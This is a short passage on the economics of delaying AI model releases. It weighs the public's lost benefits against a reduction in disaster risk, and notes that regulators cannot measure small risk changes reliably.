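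Delay also costs the public. If a model would bring its users $2 billion of benefits a month, holding it back for three months costs them $6 billion, or somewhat less if they get some of those benefits later. To justify a $6 billion cost, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can reliably measure such a small change in risk, so regulators will sometimes delay safe models or approve dangerous ones.
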